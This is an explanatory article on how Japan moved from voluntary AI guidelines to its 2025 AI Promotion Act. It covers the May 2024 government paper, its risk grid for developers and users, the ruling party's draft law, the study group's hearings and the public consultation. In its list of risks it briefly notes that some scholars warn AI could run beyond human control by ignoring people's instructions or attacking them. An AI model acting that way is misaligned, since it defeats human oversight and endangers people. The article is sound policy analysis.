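# Japan's May 2024 paper "Thoughts on the AI Institutional Framework" and the making of the AI Promotion Act

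## Why Japan began to consider an AI law (2023 to spring 2024)

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 goes back to 2024, when the government asked its outside advisers whether voluntary guidelines alone could keep the risks of artificial intelligence in check or whether some companies also needed legal duties. Officials on the AI Strategy Team set out the question that May in a short paper, *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024) ("Thoughts on the AI Institutional Framework"). The AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts, discussed the paper on 22 May, and a study group under the Council then took up the question. At the time, Japan had no statute aimed at large or high-risk AI. The Penal Code and the personal information law applied to AI as they did to everything else, and the government otherwise relied on guidelines.

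### The Council and the Team

The government created both bodies in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The AI Strategy Council's minutes (2023) of its first meeting, held at the prime minister's office on 11 May, list eight members. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, chaired the Council, and Arisa Ema and Yoshihiro Kawahara came from the same university. The others were the misinformation researcher Shinichi Yamaguchi, the lawyer Jun Okada, and the heads of three companies, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Research, Kunihiro Tanaka of the cloud provider Sakura Internet and Yohei Sadoshima of the creators' agency Cork. Ministers attended, but the Council's role was advisory. The Council sits under the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, which the Chief Cabinet Secretary chairs and to which every minister belongs, according to the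 interim report by the AI Strategy Council and its study group, *中間とりまとめ*.

The AI Strategy Team consisted of officials led by Hideki Murai, first as special adviser to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida and by May 2024 as Deputy Chief Cabinet Secretary. The Team's September 2023 roster, *ＡＩ戦略チーム*, includes people from the Cabinet Office, the Digital Agency, the national cybersecurity centre, the privacy commission and four ministries. Kishida told the Council's first meeting that the Team sat under the Council, but he gave the Team its instructions directly and told it to work under Murai. The Team had already met on 24 April, according to its minutes (2023). In practice, the officials who wrote the May 2024 paper answered to the prime minister's office, and the experts who discussed it were there to comment.

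### Kinds of rule

In the debate, "hard law" meant binding statutes and regulations, such as Japan's personal information law, which a company must obey whether or not it uses AI. "Soft law" meant guidelines and standards that carry no legal obligation, such as the AI Guidelines for Business that two ministries published in April 2024.

Co-regulation combines the two. A statute sets the basic duties, and government and industry work out the details together. *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024), from the Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute, a Tokyo law firm's research arm, defines it as the government deciding what companies must do and the private sector deciding how. The Team took its example from European product law, where the statute lays down only general requirements and a manufacturer can meet them and earn the CE mark by following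 agreed technical standards.

A risk-based approach places stricter rules on more dangerous uses of AI. For example, the EU's AI Act bans some uses, requires a risk assessment for products that could cause accidents, and in many milder cases requires only a notice that AI is being used. The Team favoured this approach because uniform measures across all sectors could prevent harmless uses as well as dangerous ones.

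The last distinction is between rule-based regulation, which spells out each required act, and goal-based regulation, which sets the result and lets the company choose the means. For example, a rule-based statute on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses, might fix the number of tests and their dates. A goal-based statute would require the developer to find and reduce serious weaknesses, using whatever tests suit the model. One expert at the Council's first meeting thought Japanese law was too rule-based. The expert said its drafters define offences and duties so finely that the law misses things that need regulation and keeps restrictions that nobody needs.

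### Why guidelines came first

Japan had favoured soft law since well before ChatGPT. At a G7 ministers' meeting in Takamatsu in 2016, it proposed principles for AI development. The communications ministry issued guidelines on development in 2017 and on use in 2019, and the economy ministry issued guidelines on governance in 2022.

The Team gave three reasons for this record. First, Japan is ageing and its workforce is shrinking, and the government hoped that AI would make up part of the loss. Second, a statute takes so long to draft and bring into force that the technology has moved on by then. Third, the Team feared that detailed duties would deter innovation. This third reason is an objection to rule-based regulation more than to legislation in general, because a statute can also set goals. The time lag is harder to answer, though co-regulation partly addresses it by leaving the fast-changing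 details out of the statute.

All this reflected a worry that Japan would fall behind. The Council's *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), its tentative summary of issues, counted the failure to use AI as itself a risk. It warned that Japan might lose the ability to understand the technology's dangers if it took no part in building it. Japan's digital trade deficit, by then reportedly four trillion yen, might also widen, and its productivity might lag behind other countries'.

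### The "guardrails" of May 2023

The experts had disagreed from the start about how much soft law could achieve. At the first meeting, one member said it was unproductive simply to argue for or against hard law. This member thought well-designed regulation of grave risks to human rights, security or democracy could help businesses by making the rules clear, but that it was just as wrong to suppose a law would solve everything. Another member wanted soft law wherever possible, and asked the government to first establish which problems existing statutes could not reach. A third warned against writing safety standards in a country that had no large language model of its own, because officials would be regulating a black box and might block useful work without knowing it.

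The Council published its tentative summary on 26 May 2023, fifteen days after that meeting. The phrase that lasted comes from its argument that developers and users would benefit from limits: "There needs to be 'guardrails' in place, so to speak," in the wording of the AI Strategic Council's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*, the official English version. The members listed seven areas of concern:

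- leaks of confidential information and misuse of personal data
- easier and more sophisticated crime
- disinformation that destabilises society
- more sophisticated cyberattacks
- generative AI in schools
- copyright infringement
- unemployment

The Council also proposed an order of response, starting with companies assessing their own risks and governing themselves. Where existing law already covered a problem, such as fraud with a cloned voice, the government should apply and publicize that law. Officials should consider new measures only where existing law might fall short, taking into account what other countries were doing. The Council did not recommend an AI statute, but it left room for one by warning against treating hard and soft law as an either/or choice.

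### The Hiroshima AI Process and the new institutions

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023, and at the Hiroshima summit in May Kishida proposed joint work on generative AI, which became the Hiroshima AI Process. In December ministers agreed a policy framework consisting mainly of guiding principles for everyone in the AI business and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems. The G7 leaders endorsed the framework. By May 2024 a wider Friends Group had 49 member countries and regions.

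The framework let each country implement the principles and the code through legislation or self-regulation. Japan had led the drafting, but it still had to decide how binding these standards should be at home. It chose guidelines for the time being. The communications and economy ministries merged their three older sets of guidelines into one, took public comments between 20 January and 19 February 2024, and reported the result to the Council on 19 April, according to their *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024).

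The AI Guidelines for Business contain ten common principles, including safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. Separate parts cover developers (who build AI), providers (who offer it in a product or service) and users. The guidelines also include the Hiroshima standards for companies that work with the most advanced systems. They are not legally binding, and the ministries plan to revise them as the technology changes.

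In February 2024 the government also founded the AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency. Britain and the United States had announced theirs the previous November. The institute's staff study methods for evaluating AI systems and write practical safety guidance. It gave Japan a place to gather technical expertise whether or not the country passed an AI law, and some supporters of a statute soon proposed that developers report to it.

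### What officials saw abroad

Two foreign approaches dominated the discussion in early 2024. The EU's institutions had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved the final text in March 2024. Besides the risk tiers described above, the Act placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can be used for many purposes. They had to prepare technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and disclose information about training content. Developers of models that posed "systemic risk" also had to evaluate their models, test them against attack, secure them, and report serious incidents and energy efficiency. The threshold for this category was 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) in training. Fines could reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

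The American approach began with voluntary commitments, which the White House obtained in July 2023 from leading developers, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 then used the Defense Production Act, a national security statute, to require reports from companies developing powerful models with possible military or other dangerous uses. Until the Commerce Department defined which models were covered, the requirement applied to those trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data.

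The tenfold gap between the two general thresholds mattered in practice. The Team cited an outside estimate of 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model. By that estimate, GPT-4's total was twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one.

The Team nonetheless stressed that the EU and the United States both placed legal duties on the developers of the largest AI models. The EU had written broad hard law and would fill in the details with standards, while the United States relied mainly on soft law but had added a binding duty for the largest models. Japan placed no legal duties on these developers.

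### The ruling party's proposals

Politicians in the governing Liberal Democratic Party had been pressing the point for a year. In April 2023 the party's AI project team argued in its *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023) that Japan should reconsider its distance from Western regulation. In February 2024, five lawyers and scholars who worked with the project team drafted a law. One of them, Jun Okada, was also one of the Council's eight members, so the Council was familiar with the proposal.

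Tonomura, Okada and colleagues (2024), in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, called it the Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI and aimed it at "frontier" models, the most capable of their day. The state would designate the developers of foundation models above a certain scale and of a certain purpose. Each designated developer would then have seven duties, which the drafters took almost directly from the American voluntary commitments:

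- test models for safety in especially high-risk areas, both in-house and through outsiders
- share information on risks with the government and other companies
- invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- have third parties look for and report vulnerabilities
- tell users when they are dealing with generative AI
- publish what the model can and cannot do
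- promote research on risks to society

Under this system of co-regulation, companies and industry bodies would write the standards specifying what the duties required, and developers would report regularly to the government or to a body such as Japan AISI. The government would publish its assessment and could demand corrections. If a developer failed in its duties or an incident occurred, officials could call for further reports and inspect its premises, and violations could bring fines or criminal penalties. The drafters left some of the hardest questions open, including the size threshold, the amount of the fines and how far the law would apply to foreign companies.

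The Team's case for acting rested on two scenarios. In the first, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process offers a frontier model in Japan, and the government knows nothing about its training data or security. In the second, something goes wrong with a Western model, and the developer attends first to the American and European authorities, which can compel it to answer. The Japanese government then learns less, and learns it later. The second scenario is more persuasive because a legal duty to report would let Japan demand information from a company that already does business there. A developer abroad with little to lose in Japan might ignore the law, and the Team itself noted how hard enforcement is in cyberspace.

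The drafters also drew a stronger conclusion from foreign trends than the Team did. They saw Europe, the United States and China all moving from soft law to hard law, with Japan as the exception. Their view of the United States relied heavily on an executive order, which a new president revoked in January 2025.

BSA (2024), a trade group for software companies, supported the draft's aims and welcomed the role it gave to the private sector. On the same day, 11 April 2024, the project team published its own conclusions in the party's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), after 33 meetings whose speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The party wanted Japan to become the world's most "AI-friendly" country and kept voluntary guidelines as the basis of policy. But it asked the government to create a "minimum necessary" legal framework for models with extremely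 large risks, along the lines of the February draft. It also asked ministries to consider whether to revise existing laws for fields such as medicine, finance and automated driving. The white paper set no compute threshold and left the government to work out the framework's scope and duties.

### The study that began in November 2023

The government had by then been examining the question since November 2023, when the Cabinet Office began studying how to make companies follow codes of conduct such as the AI Guidelines for Business, and how to encourage the use of AI. The guidelines were still in draft and came out five months later.

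Two complaints had prompted the study. Some critics doubted that self-regulation would reduce the risks enough, and others argued that healthy competition might require regulation. The Team did not explain the second complaint, but the reasoning is familiar from other industries. A company that pays for testing and security is at a disadvantage against one that skips them, and a legal duty on both removes that disadvantage. Some also told the Team that regulation would make people more comfortable with AI and so increase its use.

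The Team weighed this against the cost of compliance and the risk that companies would avoid lawful projects. If foreign developers could evade a duty, it would also fall mainly on the companies that obeyed it, which would weaken the fair-competition argument. The Team concluded that if Japan did turn to hard law, it would first have to show why the law was necessary and fair, and make clear what the law would require.

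## The options in the May 2024 paper

The AI Strategy Team's 18-page paper went to the AI Strategy Council on 22 May 2024 as material for discussion and did not commit the government to any new rules. The Team wrote that Japan should study whether it needed a new statute. It called its scheme "one way of thinking" and marked the summary slides as provisional. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a survey of AI rules in several jurisdictions, mistakenly credits the paper to the Council. In July, the Council cited the paper in the document that set up the AI Institutional Study Group, as a basis for the group's work.

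### Six groups of risk

The Team sorted the risks that might call for special measures into six groups:

- unsafe products and services, such as a medical device, vehicle or robot that malfunctions and injures someone
- violations of human rights, including intrusive surveillance, defamation with generated images, and discrimination in hiring or by courts and officials
- threats to security and more crime, from weapons and terrorism to cyberattacks, fraud and disinformation that undermines democracy
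- damage to property, for example through investment fraud or leaks of company information used in training
- infringement of intellectual property
- other risks

The last group included job losses, the concentration of data and profits in a few developers, and the lack of high-performing AI in languages with few speakers. It also included a single sentence saying that some scholars warn AI could run beyond human control, for instance by ignoring people's instructions or attacking them. The Team did not name these scholars, assess their warning or tie any of its proposals to it.

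The Team covered national security only where it involved civilian AI, as with disinformation and "dual-use" models, which have both civilian and military uses. It left out the rest because the government was studying national security separately and wanted to keep some of that work confidential.

### The case for and against hard law

Public confidence was the main argument for binding rules. The Team weighed this against compliance costs, the risk of discouraging lawful projects, and the difficulty of enforcing rules online against Japanese or foreign companies. It reported these as points that people had made or might make, and gave no figures for either side.

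The arguments depend partly on how many companies a law covers and whether it can be enforced. A law limited to a few very large developers would impose costs on few firms, so its chilling effect would be smaller. Enforcement is a more serious problem, because the public has little reason to feel safer if foreign developers can ignore the law.

The Team proposed using soft law as far as possible and studying what binding rules Japan needed for high-risk uses and for AI that could lead to crime or human rights violations. Any such rules had to be flexible and compatible with those abroad. They did not have to be identical, but the government should explain where and why they differed, so that start-ups and foreign companies could do business with confidence.

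### The grid

The Team then arranged the options in a grid. One axis separates developers from providers and users, and the other separates high-impact, high-risk AI from low-impact, low-risk AI. A fifth box covers the government itself, and online platforms are listed separately.

| Box | Who it covers | What the Team pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers of high-risk AI | Possibly a new statute to supplement the guidelines |
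| 2 | Developers of low-risk AI | Guidelines |
| 3 | Providers and users of high-risk AI | Sector law, with guidelines alongside |
| 4 | Providers and users of low-risk AI | Guidelines and voluntary certification |
| 5 | Government | Careful procurement, information on risks, and possible action against misused AI |
| Separate | Online platforms | Law on online content and industry commitments |

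A large foundation model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and offered for general use would probably belong in box 1, where the open question is whether to impose duties by statute. Its training total is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below the American reporting threshold. The Team proposed no threshold of its own, so Japan could not settle the question from the training total alone.

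A start-up that trains a small model to sort customers' emails belongs in box 2. The AI Guidelines for Business would apply to it, but it would have no new legal duties.

A manufacturer that sells AI software for reading medical scans is a provider in box 3. Japan's law on pharmaceuticals and medical devices already covers the product. The health minister must approve the riskiest devices before they are sold, after a review of their structure, use and performance that draws on evidence such as clinical trials. The basic approach to the review is the same with or without AI, although AI devices also have their own evaluation methods and measures. The doctor who uses the software makes the diagnosis and is responsible for the final judgement.

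The companies behind one product can fall into different boxes. If the manufacturer built its software on the large foundation model, the manufacturer would be in box 3 and the model's developer would remain in box 1. The health ministry can check whether the device reads scans safely, but it may have no way to correct a security flaw in the underlying model.

### Box 1: developers of high-risk AI

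This kind of gap was one of the Team's reasons for considering a statute. Once many companies and people are using a model, it is hard to deal with its risks at the user level. The Team also mentioned security, systemic risks and the response to incidents. It thought asking large developers and platforms to act could be effective, since anyone in Japan might become an AI user.

A developer might need staff and procedures for managing risks, and might have to give information to other companies that depend on its model. The Team wanted to base these duties on the Hiroshima AI Process, including measures to assess and reduce risks. Unlike the lawyers and scholars behind the February draft law, the Team proposed no list of duties and no penalties for this box.

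The law's purpose would be to protect people's lives, freedom, property and fundamental rights by making AI safer and more reliable. The Team also wanted to consider dual-use risks, criminal misuse and economic security. It noted that the EU put more weight on human rights and the United States on security, but that both concentrated on how companies organise themselves and what they disclose. A law's purpose affects which models it should cover, because lawmakers concerned with security would look first at what a model can do, while those concerned with discrimination would look at where people use it.

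The Team doubted that size alone could determine the scope of regulation, because a model's performance may not keep rising in proportion to its size. It suggested considering size together with use and other factors. In *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* (2025), Hiroki Habuka, a fellow at the Washington think tank CSIS, described the Chinese company DeepSeek's model as high-performance, small-scale and low-cost. A threshold based on size could miss such a model. But with a fixed number, developers can work out in advance whether the law applies to them. A test that weighs several factors gives them less certainty, although the Team itself insisted that any hard law be clear.

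The law would also have to cover AI that foreign companies supply to Japan. The Team suggested that if a developer ignored its duties, the government could consider measures at the stage where others provide or use the AI. For example, it might act against a Japanese company that builds the foreign model into its own product. Officials could enforce measures against that company more easily than against the developer, but the company would then suffer for the developer's refusal to comply.

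The Team favoured co-regulation for the details, with a specialist body such as Japan AISI working with industry on the guidelines and standards. For instance, the statute might require developers to test for dangerous weaknesses, and a standard would describe suitable tests.

### Boxes 2 to 4: guidelines and sector law

The Team wanted to avoid regulating low-risk developers because many of them are start-ups and researchers. It asked them to follow the guidelines on matters such as safety, training data and incidents, and suggested studying a certification scheme for products. To give the guidelines more force without a statute, it also suggested that the government could support developers, for example by helping with data, and in return ask them to follow the guidelines and publish their policies on managing AI.

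Box 3 relies mainly on the laws that already govern each industry. Self-driving vehicles need government approval under the Road Transport Vehicle Act, based on the conditions in which their automated systems are meant to operate. In consumer credit, certain lenders may use AI to estimate how much a customer can repay, but not in ways that risk unfair discrimination. The Team thought each ministry should consider whether its statutes needed new rules for AI. Where an important service had no such statute, the Team wanted more discussion of specific problems first, with the guidelines applying in the meantime.

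In several fields, including infrastructure and hiring, officials were not considering changes to the law because AI only assisted people's decisions. The Team gave the example of software that screens recorded job interviews, where a person checks every candidate the software rejects. It wrote that if AI came to replace human judgement, the government would need to consider new measures. This test can be difficult to apply, because a recruiter who routinely confirms the software's rejections still formally makes the decision, even though the software largely determines the outcome. The Cabinet Office was to survey how critical infrastructure and similar fields used AI and managed its risks, and report back to the Council.

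Providers and users in box 4 would follow the guidelines. They could publish policies on how they manage AI, suited to the AI's purpose and the organisation's size, and have a third party certify their practices. Private groups were already considering such services, which the Team hoped would spread.

### Box 5: procurement and misuse

The government can influence the market through its purchases without regulating it. The Team pointed out that the standards officials set for buying and using AI also affect other organisations. The Digital Agency planned to revise its guidance on using generative AI in government, partly in response to the AI Guidelines for Business.

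The government would also collect information on AI that people use to break the law or violate human rights. The Team described a response that starts after harm has occurred, or when it seems likely:

1. The government or a related agency investigates.
2. It publishes its findings and warns the public and businesses.
3. If necessary, it might order improvements or name the company responsible.

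The Information-technology Promotion Agency, which houses Japan AISI, already carries out the first two steps for software by investigating its security and publishing measures for companies or users to take. The Team suggested studying a similar system for AI at Japan AISI, along with any legal measures it would need.

The Team was less consistent about the third step. In the full paper it reported only that some people had called for improvement orders and for publicly naming companies, but in the summary slides it wrote that the government should use these measures where necessary. Naming might persuade a well-known company to fix its product, but it would do little against an anonymous group that made a tool for fraud.

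### Platforms, disinformation and intellectual property

The Team treated online platforms as part of the wider problem of harmful content, whether people or AI produced it. Platforms could remove inappropriate material, and parliament had passed a law in May 2024 that required large platforms to respond faster to illegal and harmful content and to be more open about how they handle it. The communications ministry was studying further measures and expected to report that summer.

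Under the technical options, developers could add digital watermarks to generated content, creators could attach information about where their content came from, and platforms could detect and label AI output. The Team noted that a developer's watermark could not prove who made something unless the creator also took part. It suggested considering a duty to label deepfakes, and also promoting voluntary commitments like the one on deceptive election content that large technology companies had agreed in Munich.

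On intellectual property, the Team proposed no new AI statute and mostly summarised work by other parts of government. A government panel wanted to combine law, technology and contracts, partly because intellectual property statutes do not directly protect things like an artist's style or a person's voice. A separate panel had explained in March how existing copyright law applied to AI, including how far the exception in Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act covers AI training. That article allows the use of works for purposes other than enjoying what they express, unless this unreasonably harms the copyright owner's interests.

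### Regulatory capture

The Team warned that if Japan regulated AI, the regulators might fall under the influence of the companies they supervised, a problem known as regulatory capture. Because it is hard to see how AI systems work, officials may depend on developers to explain them.

To address this problem, the paper proposed using private-sector expertise in enforcement and gathering specialists in a joint body such as Japan AISI, whether or not the government introduced regulation. Using private-sector expertise could make the problem worse, because many of the people who understand the largest models work for the companies that build them. Co-regulation adds to the risk because industry helps write the standards. Independent specialists at Japan AISI would help if the institute could recruit enough of them.

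### The Council's discussion

A Council member made a similar point under an earlier agenda item at the same meeting on 22 May. According to the AI Strategy Council's minutes (2024), the member said officials would need more expertise of their own to avoid regulatory capture, and asked how bodies such as Japan AISI could attract specialists. The minutes do not show which of the seven members present was speaking.

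The meeting lasted 40 minutes, including opening remarks by ministers, several presentations and a first round of comments on AI strategy. Members then discussed the Team's paper and broadly agreed with it. The minutes record no objection to considering binding rules for high-risk AI.

The main gap, as one supporter pointed out, was that the debate had not yet settled what "high risk" meant or what kind of legal regulation would suit it, so people were arguing about different things. This member thought much of the likely criticism would come from that vagueness rather than from the direction of the policy. The difference between boxes 1 and 2 of the grid depends on the missing definition.

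Other members wanted to adjust the approach as new uses appeared, or to combine guidelines with incentives so companies could see why they should follow the guidelines. One said the government should not leave businesses in a legal grey area. Hideki Murai, the Team's leader, closed by promising to keep studying what system would be right while hearing from scholars, companies, users and others, but he set no date for a decision.

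### How the press read it

Newspapers had been reporting firmer plans for weeks. On 1 May, Allan's *Japan Mulls Regulations for AI Development, Nikkei Says* (2024) relayed a report that the government was considering rules for large Japanese and foreign developers, with possible fines, and aimed to submit a bill in 2025. Five days later, The Japan News' *Japan mulls regulating major AI developers amid growing concern over generative AI* (2024) reported that some people in the government opposed strict rules because they might hinder innovation, so the government planned to build consensus cautiously. The Team's paper fits the second account better because it contained no plan for fines and no date for a bill.

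A draft reached the press two days before the meeting. The Japan News' *Japanese government drafts basic AI regulation policies* (2024) correctly reported that the government was considering whether to require disclosure from major developers. It also said they might have to make "certain adjustments to their systems", which an English reader could take to mean changes to the AI itself, but the final Japanese text refers to a company's internal organisation.

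After the meeting, The Japan Times (2024) reported that the Council had decided to discuss regulation, mainly of generative AI developers, as early as that summer. The minutes record no such decision, although the Council set up the study group in July. Habuka later wrote in the CSIS analysis that the Team had "recommended" new regulation of large foundation models. The Team made no such recommendation, but it discussed a possible statute's purpose, scope and design only for box 1.

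## How the study group narrowed the options (June 2024 to February 2025)

In May 2024 the Team was considering a law that would impose duties on developers of high-risk AI. By February 2025 the Council and its study group were instead recommending a law that mainly assigned tasks to the government and asked companies to cooperate.

### From the paper to the study group

At its meeting on 22 May, the Council also received an unpublished draft of the AI section of the government's innovation strategy, according to its minutes. The Cabinet adopted the Integrated Innovation Strategy 2024 on 4 June. The strategy's aims for AI were greater competitiveness and safety. The draft decision to set up the study group shows that the Council relied on both this strategy and the May paper when it created the group in July. The Council and the study group cited the paper in the introduction to their interim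 report of 4 February 2025, in a summary of what Japan had done so far.

This evidence shows that the paper helped set the question the group considered, but it is weaker support for the claim that the paper influenced the group's conclusions. The members mentioned the paper as background, and none of their recommendations refers to it. The interim report shares ideas with the paper, such as leaving high-risk uses to sector law, but the ruling party's April white paper had also relied on guidelines and existing statutes.

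### The members and the first meeting

The study group had 14 members. Yutaka Matsuo chaired both the group and the Council, and Akiko Murakami, the head of Japan AISI, was deputy chair. Four members came from universities or research policy: Naoto Ikegai, Fumiko Kudo, Susumu Hirano and Yuko Harayama. Five came from companies or industry bodies, including Fujitsu, the telecoms company NTT and the business federation Keidanren. The other three were a consumer adviser, Yuka Kakinuma, and two lawyers. One of the lawyers, Keiji Tonomura, is the first person named on the February draft law. No member represented artists, publishers or other copyright holders.

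It first met on 2 August 2024, jointly with the Council, at the prime minister's office. Kishida called the meeting in effect the start of the debate on whether Japan needed AI legislation. According to the two bodies' minutes, *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), he set four principles:

- deal with risks while promoting innovation, using guidelines as the base and matching measures to the size of the risk
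- design rules flexible enough for fast changes in technology and business
- follow international guidelines and make Japan's rules work alongside those of other countries
- make sure the government itself buys and uses AI properly

The principles allowed for a statute but made guidelines the starting point. The members disagreed about how far to go beyond guidelines. The minutes report their views without giving names.

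One member wanted restraint for the time being and proposed co-regulation limited to model developers. Developers would report serious incidents and report regularly on how they managed risk, and the government would monitor them. Providers and users would stay under sector law, product standards and the guidelines. In effect, the proposal was a version of box 1 in the Team's grid, with far fewer duties than the February draft law.

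Much of the argument took place after the ministers had left. One member suggested that a "small start" might be enough, as long as Japan had a flexible legal basis in place before technology got too far ahead. Such a law might allow Japan to respond effectively in an emergency and monitor foreign companies properly. Another member feared that rules stricter than America's would remove the advantage of developing AI in Japan. For risks that nobody could predict, such as those of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do many kinds of task as well as a person), this member suggested a review clause or a law that expires. The model was the personal information law, which the government must review every three years.

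A member who had explained the AI Guidelines for Business to foreign companies reported that they turned to another subject once they heard there was no penalty. Their reaction matters because most of the generative AI used in Japan comes from abroad. This member also favoured restraint, and thought the major companies followed soft law anyway, but saw a case for using legal force to obtain information.

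There was also support for enforcing existing law first. One member worried about companies using AI to assess student job applicants without evidence that its predictions were accurate. The member asked ministries to check whether these companies were obeying current law, and to propose new rules where the law fell short. Another suggested starting with public procurement, which would be easier because it concerns the government's own conduct.

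### The hearings

The group then heard from 15 people and organisations at three meetings, which the interim report lists:

- **23 August:** George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo; the education company Benesse; the city of Kobe; a network of AI research institutes; and a lawyer in private practice
- **10 September:** the AI companies ABEJA and Preferred Networks; the delivery company Yamato Transport; and a Japanese committee that works on international AI standards
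- **12 September:** Google; Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary; Meta; Osamu Sudo, a professor at Chuo University; NTT; and Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation

The list includes companies that build models and organisations that use them, but no consumer or creators' group. Two of the organisations heard appear in the report as examples. Benesse, which offers an AI tool to help children with research projects, is the example of a company that builds services on other people's AI. The members cited Kobe, which had passed its own AI ordinance in March 2024, as a local government using AI under clear rules.

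In August Matsuo had expected an interim report in the autumn. The group's list shows no meeting for the 15 weeks after 12 September.

### The draft and the order for a bill

By the time the group met again on 26 December, Shigeru Ishiba had replaced Kishida as prime minister. Members had an hour to comment on a complete draft. The study group's minutes (2024) record general support, but also unresolved questions about how much information companies would have to give the government and how new government guidelines would relate to the AI Guidelines for Business. One member said industry was watching incident reporting most closely. Another argued against starting with penalties because companies would then focus on the fine detail of their duties, and preferred a flexible arrangement that the government could build on later.

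The group and the Council met jointly and approved the draft for publication without objection. According to their minutes, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), the consumer side still asked for strict regulation of fraud, while a speaker for business praised the draft's consideration for companies. Matsuo thought the draft went beyond a simple choice between hard and soft law, because the government would gain some power to investigate and could ask companies for information.

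Ishiba then told ministers to prepare a bill for early submission to parliament. He announced an AI Strategy Headquarters made up of the whole Cabinet. The government would also issue guidelines based on the Hiroshima AI Process, investigate malicious cases and collect information from AI developers.

The public consultation opened the next day. The prime minister had therefore decided that there would be a bill, and roughly what it would contain, before anyone outside the process could comment on the draft.

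### The public consultation

The consultation ran from 27 December to 23 January and drew 4,557 comments. Of these, 4,217 came from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 companies and other organisations, according to the secretariat's published results.

Individuals mostly wrote about copyright, deepfakes, false information and the need for regulation. Many thought existing laws and guidelines were inadequate and asked for a statute with penalties. They wanted developers to disclose their training data, and mandatory watermarks or similar measures against deepfake pornography. They also asked the government to include people whose work AI companies use for training in the group's membership and hearings. Because respondents chose to take part, the totals cannot show what the public as a whole thinks.

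The organisations were more worried about burdens. They asked the government to avoid excessive investigations and certification, protect trade secrets and define its terms. Amazon urged caution about any demand to disclose training data. Microsoft wanted any duty to report incidents to cover only confirmed accidents, not near misses. Google asked officials to limit the information they collected and to follow international practice.

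But some organisations supported binding rules. The newspaper publishers' association wanted a duty to disclose training data, and the recording industry wanted developers to keep records of the works they used. SoftBank wanted Japanese and foreign companies to face the same regulation, because some foreign firms might weigh the penalties against the profits and move into legal grey areas. NTT Data, an IT services company, supported legally requiring developers to give certain information to the providers that build on their models, as the Team had suggested in May.

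The secretariat answered most comments by noting them for future reference. According to the minutes, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), it told the meeting on 4 February that the revisions did not change the report's substance. Some revisions still responded to individuals' requests. The final text suggests that the government's guidelines could cover steps to reduce harmful outputs, disclosure of an AI system's risks, and "appropriate" transparency about training data. It also notes that some countries require labels on AI-generated content, but neither passage creates or recommends a duty.

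The members made a few other changes to the December draft. They added human rights, particularly privacy, to the principles that officials must respect when they ask companies for information. Their stated goal in the draft was to make Japan the easiest country in which to research, develop and deploy AI. In the final version, it was to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, with a system based on "human-centred" values.

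The Council and the study group approved the final report without objection. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, said the government aimed to submit a bill during that session of parliament.

### What the report recommended

In their interim report, the Council and the study group called for a statute that would do three main things. First, it should strengthen a central body for AI policy, which would write a national strategy and could ask ministries to cooperate. Second, it should provide for voluntary government guidelines for companies, based on the Hiroshima AI Process. Third, it should let the government study how organisations develop and use AI, and ask Japanese and foreign companies for information.

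The third part also covers serious incidents. If AI used in Japan violated people's rights, or seemed likely to, the government would investigate the cause, advise those responsible where necessary and tell the public what it had learned. The Team had proposed investigations and public warnings for misused AI. The third part extends these to AI in general but leaves out the improvement orders that the Team had mentioned. A Cabinet Office slide summary of the scheme had gone further and proposed studying measures to remove AI that people were likely to misuse.

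The report's approach to high-risk uses is close to the paper's. Ministries would continue to regulate medical devices, self-driving vehicles and essential services under existing laws, and consider new rules if a risk emerged that those laws could not address. The members also supported procurement guidelines and kept certification as an option.

The members departed furthest from the paper on box 1 of the grid. They recommended guidelines for AI in wide general use and a general legal basis for requesting cooperation, but not special duties for developers of high-risk AI or the regular reports proposed in August. Hiroki Habuka called the result a "light touch" in the CSIS analysis published later that month.

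This choice does little to address the Team's two scenarios, an accident with a Western model and an unknown model from outside the Hiroshima AI Process. In the first, the developer may still answer demands that carry legal force before a Japanese request that carries no penalty. In the second, if the developer refuses to answer, Japan can investigate only with information from other sources. The members wanted foreign companies covered on the same terms as Japanese ones, and suggested dealing with them through their offices or representatives in Japan. That would help with Google or Microsoft, but not with a developer that has no office or representative there.

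### The reasons, and how well they hold

The members' main rule was that statutory restrictions should apply only to problems that officials cannot expect companies to deal with voluntarily. They did not identify those problems. An association of financial companies asked for specific cases, and JEITA, the electronics industry association, asked the government to explain its reasons whenever it decided that voluntary action would not be enough.

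Members also argued that existing law already deals with many harms, citing criminal cases involving a celebrity's face placed on a pornographic video, a computer virus written with generative AI, and a fraud using an AI-generated woman. These cases show that the Penal Code can be applied to people who use AI to commit familiar crimes, but not that it can require developers to test or secure a model before release, which was the gap the Team had considered filling.

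The members also argued that Japanese companies take the law so seriously that new rules might make them hesitate over legal research and services. JEITA questioned basing policy on this, since many of the companies supplying generative AI in Japan are foreign. The argument, like the Team's concern about deterring lawful projects, is stronger against broad rules than narrow ones.

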